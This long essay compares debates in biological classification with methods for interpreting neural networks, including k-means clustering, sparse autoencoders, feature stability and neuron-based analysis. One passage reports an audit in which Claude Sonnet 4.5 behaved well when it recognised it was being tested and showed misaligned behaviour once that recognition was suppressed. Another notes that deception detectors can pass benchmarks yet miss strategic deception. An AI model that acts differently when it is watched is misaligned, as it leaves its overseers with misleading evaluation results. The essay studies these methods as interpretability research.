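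Early anatomists recognised homologous parts without a family tree. One test was position, since a bone may change shape but usually keeps the same neighbours. Another was development, since they assumed that homologous parts grow from the same part of the embryo. Both tests can fail. The development test fails for the gut, which is homologous in all vertebrates but forms from the roof of an embryonic cavity in sharks and from the floor in lampreys.

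Cladists therefore judge homology by the tree. A trait is probably homologous in two species if a single origin in a common ancestor best explains which species have it. Cladists also build the tree from traits, but the reasoning isn't circular, because they use many traits together and any one of them can conflict with the rest. If warm blood groups birds with mice but dozens of other traits group birds with crocodiles, warm blood probably arose twice.

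Two structures can also be homologous at one level and not at another. The gene pax-6 helps build both the compound eyes of insects and the camera-like eyes of vertebrates. The gene is homologous in the two groups, but according to Brigandt the eyes do not descend from a common ancestral eye. The vertebrate gut is the opposite case, a homologous organ that develops in different ways. So whether two larger structures share components isn't enough to determine whether they are homologous.

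### The case for each school

Pheneticists thought evolutionary history was too speculative a basis for classification. The leading evolutionary taxonomists, Ernst Mayr and George Gaylord Simpson, relied on trained judgement to decide which traits mattered, and another expert might have judged differently. Sneath and Sokal wanted a procedure that would give the same result whoever carried it out. They also hoped a classification based on many traits would be useful for many purposes and would predict traits nobody had yet examined. They thought the study of descent was legitimate but separate from classification, and in 1965 Sokal and Joseph Camin published one of the early numerical methods for inferring descent.

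Repeatability is an advantage, particularly for classifying bacteria, which have left few useful fossils. But two people who run the same program will agree only if they start with the same traits and the same measure, and choosing those still takes expert judgement. Overall similarity also mixes likenesses that have different causes. In the table, the match on teeth is inherited from a distant ancestor. If the table had included a mouse, its match with the bird on warm blood would have come from convergence, but the procedure would have counted both matches the same way. A pheneticist could reply that if traits reliably go together, predictions from them will work whatever the reason, much as Slater argues about natural kinds. That seems fair as long as the new cases are like the old ones, but a biologist who knows why two animals match has a better idea of when the likeness will stop.

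Cladistics is hardest to apply to bacteria, because they can pass genes to cells that are not their offspring, sometimes across species. This process, called horizontal gene transfer, is one way that antibiotic resistance spreads. A bacterium may have most of its genes from one lineage and a few from others, so trees drawn from different genes can disagree even if each is correct. A cladist can still try to reconstruct the tree of cell divisions, but that tree won't explain where all of the bacterium's traits came from.

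Cladists also have trouble identifying ancestors. They recognise groups by their novelties, and an ancestor has no novelty that sets it apart from its own descendants, so it is hard to show that a particular fossil species is an ancestor. In the 1970s Gareth Nelson circulated an unpublished manuscript arguing that a cladogram shows only how novelties are nested and is not a family tree. The few species that have one trait sit inside the larger set that has another. A cladogram that joins the crocodile with the bird fits a history in which both descend from some unknown animal, but also one in which birds descend from crocodiles. Opponents called Nelson and like-minded colleagues, such as Norman Platnick, "pattern cladists".

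Cladists originally ignored the teeth of lizards and crocodiles because both had inherited them from an older ancestor. Pattern cladists can't give this reason, since their method makes no assumptions about ancestry. They can still say that teeth mark out a larger group, which includes salamanders, and so can't mark out a smaller group within it. This works as a rule for drawing diagrams, but it doesn't explain why traits nest so neatly, whereas common descent does.

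Mayr objected to cladistics for a different reason. He accepted that crocodiles are closer relatives of birds than of lizards, but thought that a classification should also reflect how much each branch had changed. Birds had changed a great deal, so he kept crocodiles with the other reptiles and put birds in a group of their own. This makes "reptiles" a paraphyletic group, an ancestor with only some of its descendants. *Two kinds of natural classification, and hybrid classifications* (2010) criticises mixing the two criteria because the order of branching is a fact about the world, while the amount of difference depends on what strikes the observer. Someone told only that crocodiles are reptiles can't tell which criterion was used. A commenter on that essay replied that similarity may have causes too. Sharks, tuna and dolphins, for example, have similar shapes because they are all large predators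 that live in water.

### Whales, fish and tomatoes

The same disagreement comes up over everyday words. Zack M. Davis (2021) argues in *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* that dolphins don't belong with fish, because an animal's genome is a cause of nearly all its other features. A blowhole is evidence that an animal is a dolphin, and therefore that it has flippers. But someone who already knows the animal is a dolphin learns nothing about its flippers from the blowhole. Statisticians call this conditional independence, and for Davis it explains why clusters of similar animals exist.

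It also explains why people can learn new things about a category. Davis couldn't find out how many bones a dolphin has, but was confident that nearly all members of a given dolphin species have the same number. Finned, swimming animals share some features because they all live in water, but knowing that an animal belongs to this category reveals little else about it. For example, nobody could guess from a dolphin's fins that it is warm-blooded, has eyelids and nurses its young.

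In a reply to a reader, Davis illustrates the idea with three lists of ten numbers:

- u = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- v = (1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2)
- w = (3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

The list u matches v in three places and w in seven. A good language might have words for both pairs, but people will probably talk about u and w more often, because they match in more ways. This reasoning is closer to phenetics than the essay's title suggests. Similarly, the crocodile in the table matches the lizard in five places and the bird in three, so by this count it belongs with the lizard. Davis would probably accept this, since the essay defends paraphyletic categories such as reptiles, monkeys and fish. Davis values ancestry because relatives are usually similar in many ways, including ways that nobody has checked.

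The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander raised the hypothetical case of whales that evolve for another billion years, until they resemble fish in 99 per cent of ways and mammals in 1 per cent. Davis agreed that insisting on classing them by ancestry would then make no sense. A strict cladist couldn't agree, because the whales would still be descended from mammals.

Other readers defended categories based on a way of life. One pointed out that a botanist classes tomatoes as fruit and a cook classes them as vegetables, and that both are right for their purposes. Another noted that "carnivore" is a useful word although meat-eaters don't form a clade. A third argued that an animal's niche produces similarities just as its ancestry does. Dolphins breathe air because their ancestors did, but they swim rather like fish because of how water behaves. Davis accepted that people need words for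 such categories, and claimed only that categories based on ancestry are useful in more situations.

The philosopher John Dupré goes further in *Are Whales Fish?* and denies that "fish" is a scientific category at all. Even the usual scientific-sounding definition has exceptions. Some tuna keep their bodies as much as 20 degrees warmer than the water, and one lungfish gets only about a tenth of its oxygen through its gills. He thinks everyday categories can be as real as biological ones but serve different interests. Onions, for example, are a good category for cooks, however botanists classify them. Children could learn that whales are "mammalian fish" without learning any less biology.

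Davis points out that Aristotle already listed cetaceans separately from fish, more than two thousand years before anyone knew about their ancestry, so the differences were evidently noticeable without that knowledge. This casts doubt on Dupré's suspicion that people stopped calling whales fish out of misplaced respect for science. Dupré is still right that biology can't determine what a word is for. Someone studying how a poison spreads through the sea may do well to group dolphins with tuna, while a vet treating a sick dolphin would do better to group it with other mammals.

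### Why neither school simply won

The biologists' dispute faded before anyone had settled these questions. Kranke argues that molecular phylogenetics, the modern study of evolutionary trees, began outside the dispute, although historians often say that the cladists won. In 1966, the physical chemist Margaret Dayhoff and the mathematician Richard Eck published the first computer-generated tree based on molecules, using proteins. Neither they nor the other pioneers had trained in taxonomy, and most of them were unaware of the dispute. They wanted to know how molecules had evolved and had no particular interest in classifying animals.

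As molecular data took over in the 1980s, the new field absorbed methods from both schools. Parsimony remains in use, although many researchers now prefer maximum likelihood, which selects the tree that makes the observed sequences most probable under an explicit model of evolution. Textbooks still include the pheneticists' averaging procedure, but biologists now use it to estimate ancestry, which its inventors said a phenogram did not represent. The cladists therefore did rather better on the question of what a tree should depict than Kranke's even-handed account suggests. Kranke answers that the molecular biologists had been interested in ancestry all along and didn't need cladists to persuade them.

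The averaging procedure can recover ancestry if all lineages change at about the same rate, because the number of differences between two species is then proportional to the time since they separated, and the most similar pair is also the most closely related. The lizard, the crocodile and the bird don't meet this condition. After birds and crocodiles separated, the line leading to birds changed in five of the table's traits, while the crocodile's line changed in none. The crocodile therefore still looks like a lizard, and the procedure joins the wrong pair. The uneven rates are visible in the similarities. If the rates had been steady and the lizard and the crocodile were the closest relatives, the bird would match both of them about equally often. Instead it matches the crocodile on three traits and the lizard on none, but the procedure hides this difference by averaging the two figures.

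## Grouping activations by similarity, and what the analyst contributes

A researcher who clusters a network's activations must decide what to measure, how to compare it and when to stop dividing, much as a pheneticist does when grouping organisms by overall similarity. The simplest method is k-means, which puts each activation in exactly one group. The most widely used is the sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation as a mixture of several entries from a learned dictionary. Neither method needs labels from a person, but that alone doesn't show that whatever it finds was already in the network.

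### K-means, step by step

The researcher first picks a layer and a set of texts, runs the model on the texts and records the activation at each token. K-means then works like this:

1. Decide how to measure distance, and whether to rescale the activations beforehand.
2. Choose the number of clusters, k, and place k centres in the space, usually at random.
3. Assign each activation to its nearest centre.
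4. Move each centre to the average of the activations assigned to it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no activation changes cluster.

The aim is to make the sum of squared distances from the activations to their centres as small as possible.

The four points (0, 0), (0, 3), (2, 0) and (2, 3) are the corners of a rectangle 2 units wide and 3 high. Splitting them into a bottom pair and a top pair puts the cluster centres at (1, 0) and (1, 3). Every point is then 1 unit from its centre, so the sum of squared distances is 4. Splitting them into a left pair and a right pair puts every point 1.5 units from its centre, and the sum is 9. The best clustering into two groups therefore separates bottom from top.

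If we halve the second axis, the rectangle is only 1.5 units high. Separating bottom from top still gives 4, but separating left from right now gives 4 × 0.75² = 2.25, so the best clustering is now left and right.

A change like this may make no difference to a network. If the next layer simply multiplies the numbers by its weights, halving one number for every input and doubling the weights applied to it leaves the outputs exactly the same, but k-means could return different clusters.

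The result also depends on the starting centres. If the centres in the original rectangle start at (0, 1.5) and (2, 1.5), each point is already nearest to the centre on its own side, and each centre is already the average of its two points. K-means therefore stops there with a sum of 9, even though the other split gives 4.

In a recent experiment, a researcher recorded nearly 25 million activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The researcher subtracted the mean, scaled every activation to length 1 and used k-means to fit 64 clusters to a random million of them. Repeatedly splitting clusters in two produced 2,048. Many of the clusters looked sensible. One contained nouns, which split into physical things and social or abstract ones. Three small clusters each contained the word "in", one after verbs, one in medical texts and one at the start of sentences.

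To test whether the clusters were coherent, the researcher showed a language model two sets of 20 text snippets, one drawn from a single cluster and the other with one snippet from each of 20 other clusters. The model picked out the real cluster about 97 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the entries of a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer. The comparison favours k-means because, with 64 clusters, the 20 snippets were the most typical of about 161,000 candidates, whereas those for an autoencoder entry came from only about 39.

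So the clusters are coherent, at least near their centres. But the judge did almost as well with 64 clusters as with 2,048, so this test can't show how many clusters the model has. Some splits also looked arbitrary. When the verb cluster split, "is", "was" and "are" ended up on both sides. The researcher also didn't check whether the clusters would reappear from a different random start or in an untrained network. Other researchers have run both checks on sparse autoencoders.

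### The sparse autoencoder and its objective

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. Given an activation x, the encoder computes a list of strengths z, one for each entry in the dictionary, and most of them are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by multiplying each entry's direction by its strength and adding up the results:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, m is the size of the dictionary, d₁ to dₘ are the directions of its entries, and b is a constant vector. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard quantity that it minimises:

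L = average over x of ( ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ )

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. In the second, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the strengths, and λ is a number the analyst chooses. A larger λ means fewer active entries and a worse reconstruction. Developers usually fix the length of every direction at 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

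Neither term depends on what the network does with the activation afterwards, so the dictionary can learn entries that don't match how the network uses its activations. Suppose a network records how red an object is on one axis and how cube-shaped it is on another, and uses the two separately. A red cube produces the activation (3, 4). A dictionary with one entry for red, (1, 0), and one for cubes, (0, 1), reconstructs this activation exactly with strengths of 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ. A single entry for red cubes, (0.6, 0.8), also reconstructs it exactly, with a strength of 5 and a penalty of 5λ. If red cubes are common and the dictionary has room, training will therefore tend to produce a red-cube entry, although the network never treats red cubes as a unit.

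The version with the penalty is often called a ReLU autoencoder, after the function that replaces negative strengths with zero. A TopK autoencoder has no penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the largest strengths. In a JumpReLU autoencoder, an entry is active only when its strength exceeds a learned threshold.

The analyst's choices in the two methods correspond fairly closely:

| Choice | K-means | Sparse autoencoder |
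|---|---|---|
| Material | Layer and texts | Layer and texts |
| Closeness | Distance, after any rescaling | Squared reconstruction error |
| Number of groups | k | Dictionary size |
| Groups per activation | Always one | Depends on λ, a threshold or a fixed limit |
| Random start | First centres | First weights |

(A more basic choice is to look for such groups at all, instead of taking the network's own neurons as the units.)

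The choice of texts can produce a feature that the model doesn't have. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features …* describes two hypothetical cases. In one, developers train a language model on text that excludes Wikipedia, and a researcher then trains an autoencoder on the model's activations for Wikipedia pages. The autoencoder's dictionary will probably acquire an entry for Wikipedia's citation style, because that entry helps reconstruct the activations, even though the model had no occasion to learn such a feature.

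In the other case, an autoencoder trained on games of Civilization and Risk has an entry that looks like "strategic deception". The model relies on something more like "power dynamics", and the deceptive moves in these games happen to produce similar activations. An alarm built on the entry would miss deception elsewhere that came from the same feature.

### What changes with the random start

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) measured how much of a dictionary depends on the autoencoder's random initial weights. They trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets those weights. They then used an algorithm to pair each entry in one dictionary with one entry in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible on average.

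They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a pair as a shared feature if its similarity was at least 0.7, an angle of at most about 45 degrees, in both the encoder and the decoder. Few pairs would pass by luck, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features each, trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, the figure was 42 per cent. Paulo and Belrose also trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, and about 35 per cent of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

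An entry can be easy to interpret and still be missing from the next run. One unmatched entry responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its partner in the other dictionary, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to characters embedded in longer words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a complete list of the features a model truly uses.

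One reply is that the recurring features may be the ones that matter. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. About 52 per cent of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. Agreement was higher than on Llama partly because these dictionaries were about an eighth of the size, and smaller dictionaries overlap more.

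The researchers then found that deleting stable entries worsened both the reconstructions and GPT-2's next-token predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The unstable entries often responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

Even the unstable entries together covered much the same part of activation space in every run, so they weren't just noise. Different sets of entries can cover the same region, just as two grids laid at different angles can cover the same field. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in artificial data by confining 20 of 100 features to a single plane. Those 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) extends the argument to concepts that lie along curved surfaces, which different runs may divide into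 different but equally valid patches.

This is a good defence of the activation space but a weaker defence of the dictionary. If only the plane or the surface recurs, it is a better candidate for the model's own unit than any named dictionary entry.

The share of features that recur also depends heavily on how the analyst sets up the autoencoder, so a stability figure should be reported with the autoencoder that produced it. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia-70M and varied how many entries were active at a time. The stable share was 64 per cent with 64 active entries, 56 per cent with 128 and 3 per cent with 256. At the last setting most entries had practically stopped responding to anything, and only about 16 per cent of the rest were stable. In the GPT-2 experiments, 81 per cent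 of a ReLU autoencoder's entries were stable, against 52 per cent for the TopK version, but the ReLU autoencoder reconstructed the activations less well.

Lim and colleagues could also predict fairly well from a single run which entries would recur in others. The best predictor was having close neighbours in the dictionary. They had expected isolated directions to recur more, because every run would have to find them. Perhaps the crowded regions matter most to the model, so every run places many entries there.

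Agreement between runs can also result from how the experimenter set them up. *Aligned Training* (2026) introduces a training method that makes dictionaries more stable, and it attributes an earlier method's apparent stability to runs that had shared their initial weights. Even when the runs start from different seeds, their agreement rules out only the random start as a source of artefacts, because they still share a layer, a set of texts and an objective. If red cubes are common in the data, every run may produce the same red-cube entry.

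### Random networks and random dictionaries

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it makes a useful control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original and the randomised models and scored how interpretable the entries were. For each entry, a language model wrote a description based on passages that activated it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the entry.

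On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped. The scores dropped almost to chance only when the researchers fed the trained network fresh random noise in place of each token. This suggests that the interpretable entries in a random network come from structure in the text. A random network still responds to a given word in a similar way each time, so its activations preserve some of that structure. An autoencoder can find it and a language model can describe it, even though the network has learned no concepts.

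The two kinds of network also differed in their later layers, where entries responded to a wider variety of tokens in the trained models, as one would expect of more abstract features, but still to only one or a few in the randomised models. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that the usual scores can fail to show when autoencoders find more in a trained network than in a randomised one. Comparing seeds distinguishes the two kinds of network better. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained their autoencoders on a randomised GPT-2, the share of stable entries collapsed.

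Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the network. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active entries. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four autoencoder designs they tested explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the data. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent, and 99.9 per cent when every feature was equally common.

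A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations quite well from the wrong parts. With real activations nobody has a list of the right ones, so the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with handicapped versions. In one version, every dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In others, they froze the encoder or the decoder completely. On Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the handicapped versions nearly matched the ordinary ones on three standard tests:

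| Test | Ordinary | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of entries | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from one entry | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing a fact by changing entries | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The second result is perhaps the least surprising, because in a dictionary of 73,728 entries, a few will track almost any concept by chance.

The entries described as "partly random" may have learned more than that label suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to another direction learned in training, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and in a space of 2,304 dimensions that is a strong resemblance. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which leaves room for a similarity of only about 0.3, the editing score fell to 0.68 and the score for predicting a concept to 0.64. With a completely frozen decoder, reconstruction was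 much worse, at 0.58 against 0.85. Training clearly has an effect, but a high score on these tests isn't good evidence that a particular entry is a unit of the model, because a dictionary that could hardly have learned such units scores nearly as well.

### The shapes that each method can find

Even a dictionary that recurs and outperforms a random one may miss concepts that don't suit its design. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out which shapes each kind of autoencoder can isolate. An entry in a ReLU or JumpReLU autoencoder is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. In Hennig's example of a ball of points inside a ring, every flat boundary leaves part of the ring on the same side as the ball, so no single entry can isolate the ball.

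TopK autoencoders have more flexible boundaries, which mostly depend on angle. But they use the same number of entries for every activation, so they work best if all concepts have the same number of dimensions. There is evidence that concepts vary in dimension. Some seem to be single directions, while language models may represent the days of the week as a circle, which needs two dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues tested both limits on artificial data. In the first test, clusters in a plane lay at different distances from the origin, and no straight line could separate an inner cluster from the rest. ReLU and JumpReLU entries had an F1 score of 1 on an outer cluster, meaning they responded to all of it and nothing else, but scored at most 0.5 on an inner one. The second test used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. A TopK autoencoder could account for 80 per cent of the variance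 within a cluster only when it had more active entries than the cluster had dimensions.

The researchers also designed their own autoencoder, SpaDE, whose entries respond to activations near a stored point. It scored 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster. On activations from an image model, some of its entries matched a single class of picture perfectly, such as French horns or petrol pumps. But SpaDE also makes an assumption, that distance separates concepts. In the first test, it tended to divide one of the clusters further. Halving an axis changes distances, as it did with the four points, so SpaDE's results may also depend on scale.

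Choosing an autoencoder therefore involves guessing how the model arranges its concepts. The guess may be good, and evidence about the model's geometry can improve it. But 96 runs of one design could produce similar results and all miss the same concept.

### If the groups are only useful

A decomposition may still be useful even if it isn't the model's own. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes a similar case. The company's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them mainly by how well they reconstructed activations. The team now thinks this was a mistake, and that researchers should judge a method by whether it helps with a concrete task. By that standard, autoencoders were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as a goal that experimenters had hidden in a model. When researchers already knew what they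 were looking for, a dataset made for the purpose usually worked better, so the team gave autoencoders a lower priority.

Its leading example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to zero because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers made a vector for this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Their understanding of the model's internals was very incomplete, but they could still correct a badly misleading result.

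Groups can also help in testing a network. A software tester may divide a program's possible inputs into classes that it should handle alike, then try a few from each class, even if nothing in the code corresponds to those classes. Similarly, a dictionary with entries for red cubes, blue cubes, red eggs and blue eggs could guide the testing of a network that represents only colour and shape. If the network treats all red cubes alike, testing a few shows how it treats the rest. Some researchers reserve the word "feature" for the variables in a network's own computation, which here would be colour and shape. The four entries wouldn't be features in that sense, but they would still save the tester a lot of work.

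This seems right, but someone who defends a dictionary only as useful has given up the main claim, that its entries are the model's concepts. The essay with the Wikipedia example treats the modest view as coherent but points out that researchers often claim more. They claim that the model understands the world through the features they have found, which is a stronger claim and needs its own evidence.

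The concession creates a practical problem when the inputs change. The four entries for cubes and eggs can't be used to predict how the network will respond to a green egg. Someone who knew that the network handled colour and shape separately could predict that it would probably still register the shape. Without that knowledge, a researcher has to test the groups again on each new kind of input. Google DeepMind similarly warns that a lie detector that caught only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do extremely well on a benchmark and fail on real strategic deception. The vector in the Sonnet audit might likewise represent a mixture of things that happened to accompany tests, and the audit could still have succeeded.

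## Whether the network supplies its own units

Much of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary changes from one training run to the next. Neurons, however, are part of the model, so a researcher can study them without choosing a dictionary size or a random seed. The model's arithmetic also treats them differently from other directions, which is the main reason to think they might be the network's own units and not the analyst's.

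### What is special about a neuron's axis

Suppose an activation in the residual stream is (5, −5), and the next layer reads it with the weights (2, 1). The result is 2 × 5 + 1 × (−5) = 5. If someone turned the whole space clockwise by about 53 degrees, the activation would become (−1, −7) and the weights would become (2, −1). The layer would still get 2 × (−1) + (−1) × (−7) = 5, and the network would behave exactly as before. The separate entries of the residual stream therefore have no special status, since any other set of perpendicular axes would do as well. (Real models also contain normalisation steps, which complicate this a little.)

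The same trick fails for neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. A function that replaces negative values with zero turns (5, −5) into (5, 0). Rotating the space first can make both entries negative, and the function then returns (0, 0), losing the 5. One can reorder the neurons, or double one neuron's activation and halve the weights that read it, without changing what the network computes, but mixing neurons together generally does change it.

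A transformer's neurons sit in its multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which process each token separately. In most recent language models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, called the gate and the up value. It passes the gate through a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative numbers and barely changes large positive ones, then multiplies the result by the up value. The gate roughly controls whether the neuron is on, and the up value can make its activation positive or negative. Researchers call the positive and negative sides the neuron's poles.

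Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe the neuron's effect as its activation times one fixed vector, which the neuron adds to the residual stream. If a block has n neurons with activations a₁ to aₙ and output vectors w₁ to wₙ, the block adds

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

A neuron with the output vector (0.5, −1) adds (1, −2) when its activation is 2, and (−1.5, 3) when its activation is −3. The activation changes the size and sign of what the neuron adds, but the result always lies along the same line. The sum of these contributions across neurons looks much like the formula for a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, except that the model itself computes this sum, while the autoencoder's is an approximation made from outside the model.

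### Why researchers stopped reading neurons

A neuron's special role in the network's arithmetic doesn't guarantee that people can interpret it. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that single neurons in vision models were no easier to interpret than random combinations of them. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In 2023 an OpenAI project used GPT-4 to write short explanations of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations, or 1.7 per cent, captured more than half of the variation in the neuron's activity.

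The leading explanation was superposition, which Elhage and colleagues studied in small artificial networks. On this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is present, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and replacing negative values with zero gives the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0. When the first two features are present together, their readings are both 0.5 instead of 1. So the arrangement works well if features are rare enough that they seldom occur together. If the two axes of this plane are neurons, all three features affect the first neuron, even if they are unrelated.

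Polysemanticity can also arise without superposition. A network can multiply two numbers using the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, which needs neurons that respond to x + y. Someone who varied x and y one at a time would see such a neuron respond to both, and might conclude that it represented two unrelated things. But this isn't superposition, because there are only two quantities and the network has room for both.

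Most researchers nevertheless accepted superposition, and that changed what they looked for. If the network had packed its features into the neurons more or less arbitrarily, researchers would have to unpack the features before studying them, which they use sparse autoencoders to do.

### There may be no complete list of features

Unpacking assumes there is a definite list of features to recover. A researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team has argued that there may be no such list. Many directions in activation space represent simple properties of the input, but a network may also compute with things that are not directions of this kind.

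One difficulty is deciding which concepts are simple. "Dog" might be one simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and a larger dictionary might have entries for greyhounds and poodles instead. Anthropic built a dictionary with 34 million entries and speculated that orders of magnitude more features remained. But a big enough dictionary could have a separate entry for every passage in the data, which would explain nothing.

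Some of a network's internal variables may also have no meaning in terms of its inputs or outputs. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter. The counter has a clear role in the program, but someone who looked for the inputs that made it go up might find no pattern. Some knowledge may not be stored in any variable. A chess network could move its knights legally because of how its circuits work, without any internal state that represents the rule. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this tacit representation.

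Finding a great many features is weak evidence that a complete list exists, though the argument doesn't prove that there is none. A network has an exact number of neurons, so anyone who takes neurons as the units has a finite list, but that list doesn't include what each neuron means. The Google DeepMind researcher also thinks that what a unit means depends on how the network uses it and may change from one context to another.

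### The return to neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped introduce the evidence for superposition, withdrew it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Goodfire, he argues that researchers misread the classic examples because their tools were poor. Gao Yunyi (2026), in *推翻一切！* ("Overturning Everything!"), a Chinese summary of the essay, explains how Cammarata's team reached a different interpretation of the cat-and-car neuron. Earlier researchers had generated images that activated the neuron as strongly as possible, but these often contained fur and whiskers because the training data included so many animals. Cammarata's team kept the generated images closer to real ones and also looked at what made the neuron's activation negative. They found that V shapes, including foxes' faces, flames and the jets from a fireboat, activated the neuron, while round faces,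 balls and wheels drove it negative.

The essay also reports an attempt to force superposition. According to Gao, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with one early layer cut from 480 neurons to 10. The ten neurons covered broader categories rather than mixing unrelated things. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is evidence against arbitrary packing, but the test was perhaps an easy one, because superposition is supposed to help with rare features and almost every photograph contains curves.

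Cammarata gives preliminary figures from an audit of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B. About 90 per cent of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining untidiness to how neurons grow during training. For example, a neuron for the sound "iy" might extend to "diy" and then to "do it yourself".

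Reactions to the essay were mixed. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it amounted to little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be roughly right, because someone can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how the neurons work together.

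A more technical study followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each layer contains many small MLP blocks called experts, and a component called a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers tested three things:

- **Sparsity.** They set the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert activations to zero on each pass. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9 per cent.
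- **Number of roles.** They traced which earlier parts of the network drove each neuron and which later parts used its output, and then grouped these circuits into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Their examples include a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.
- **Description.** AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. Using only the description, another model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text 95 per cent of the time. It could also predict the neuron's strong activations token by token, well enough to repair 73 per cent of the repairable damage from silencing the neuron.

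The 95 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because almost any passage about Colorado differs from random text in many ways. Comparing them with passages about Utah would be a harder test. The repair figure is better evidence, since it depends on how strongly the neuron fires at each token and on what the rest of the network does with the result.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judged neurons by what they add to the residual stream as well as by what activates them. They read each neuron's output vector with the J-lens, a method that estimates which words a vector at some layer would make the model more likely to produce. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two very different subjects, John the Ripper, which is a program for cracking passwords, and the evangelist John. In both cases the neuron adds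 "John". An automatic description based on the texts that activated the neuron didn't mention the name.

In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This is a share of occasions, not neurons, so it doesn't mean that 99 per cent of neurons contribute only one concept. A neuron that contributed one concept in legal texts and an unrelated one in recipes might never contribute both at once. The readings also depend on the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that the J-lens averages over some very noisy positions, and that a version that clusters the activations and mostly discards the bad clusters gives more reliable readings.

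### Are other axes just as good?

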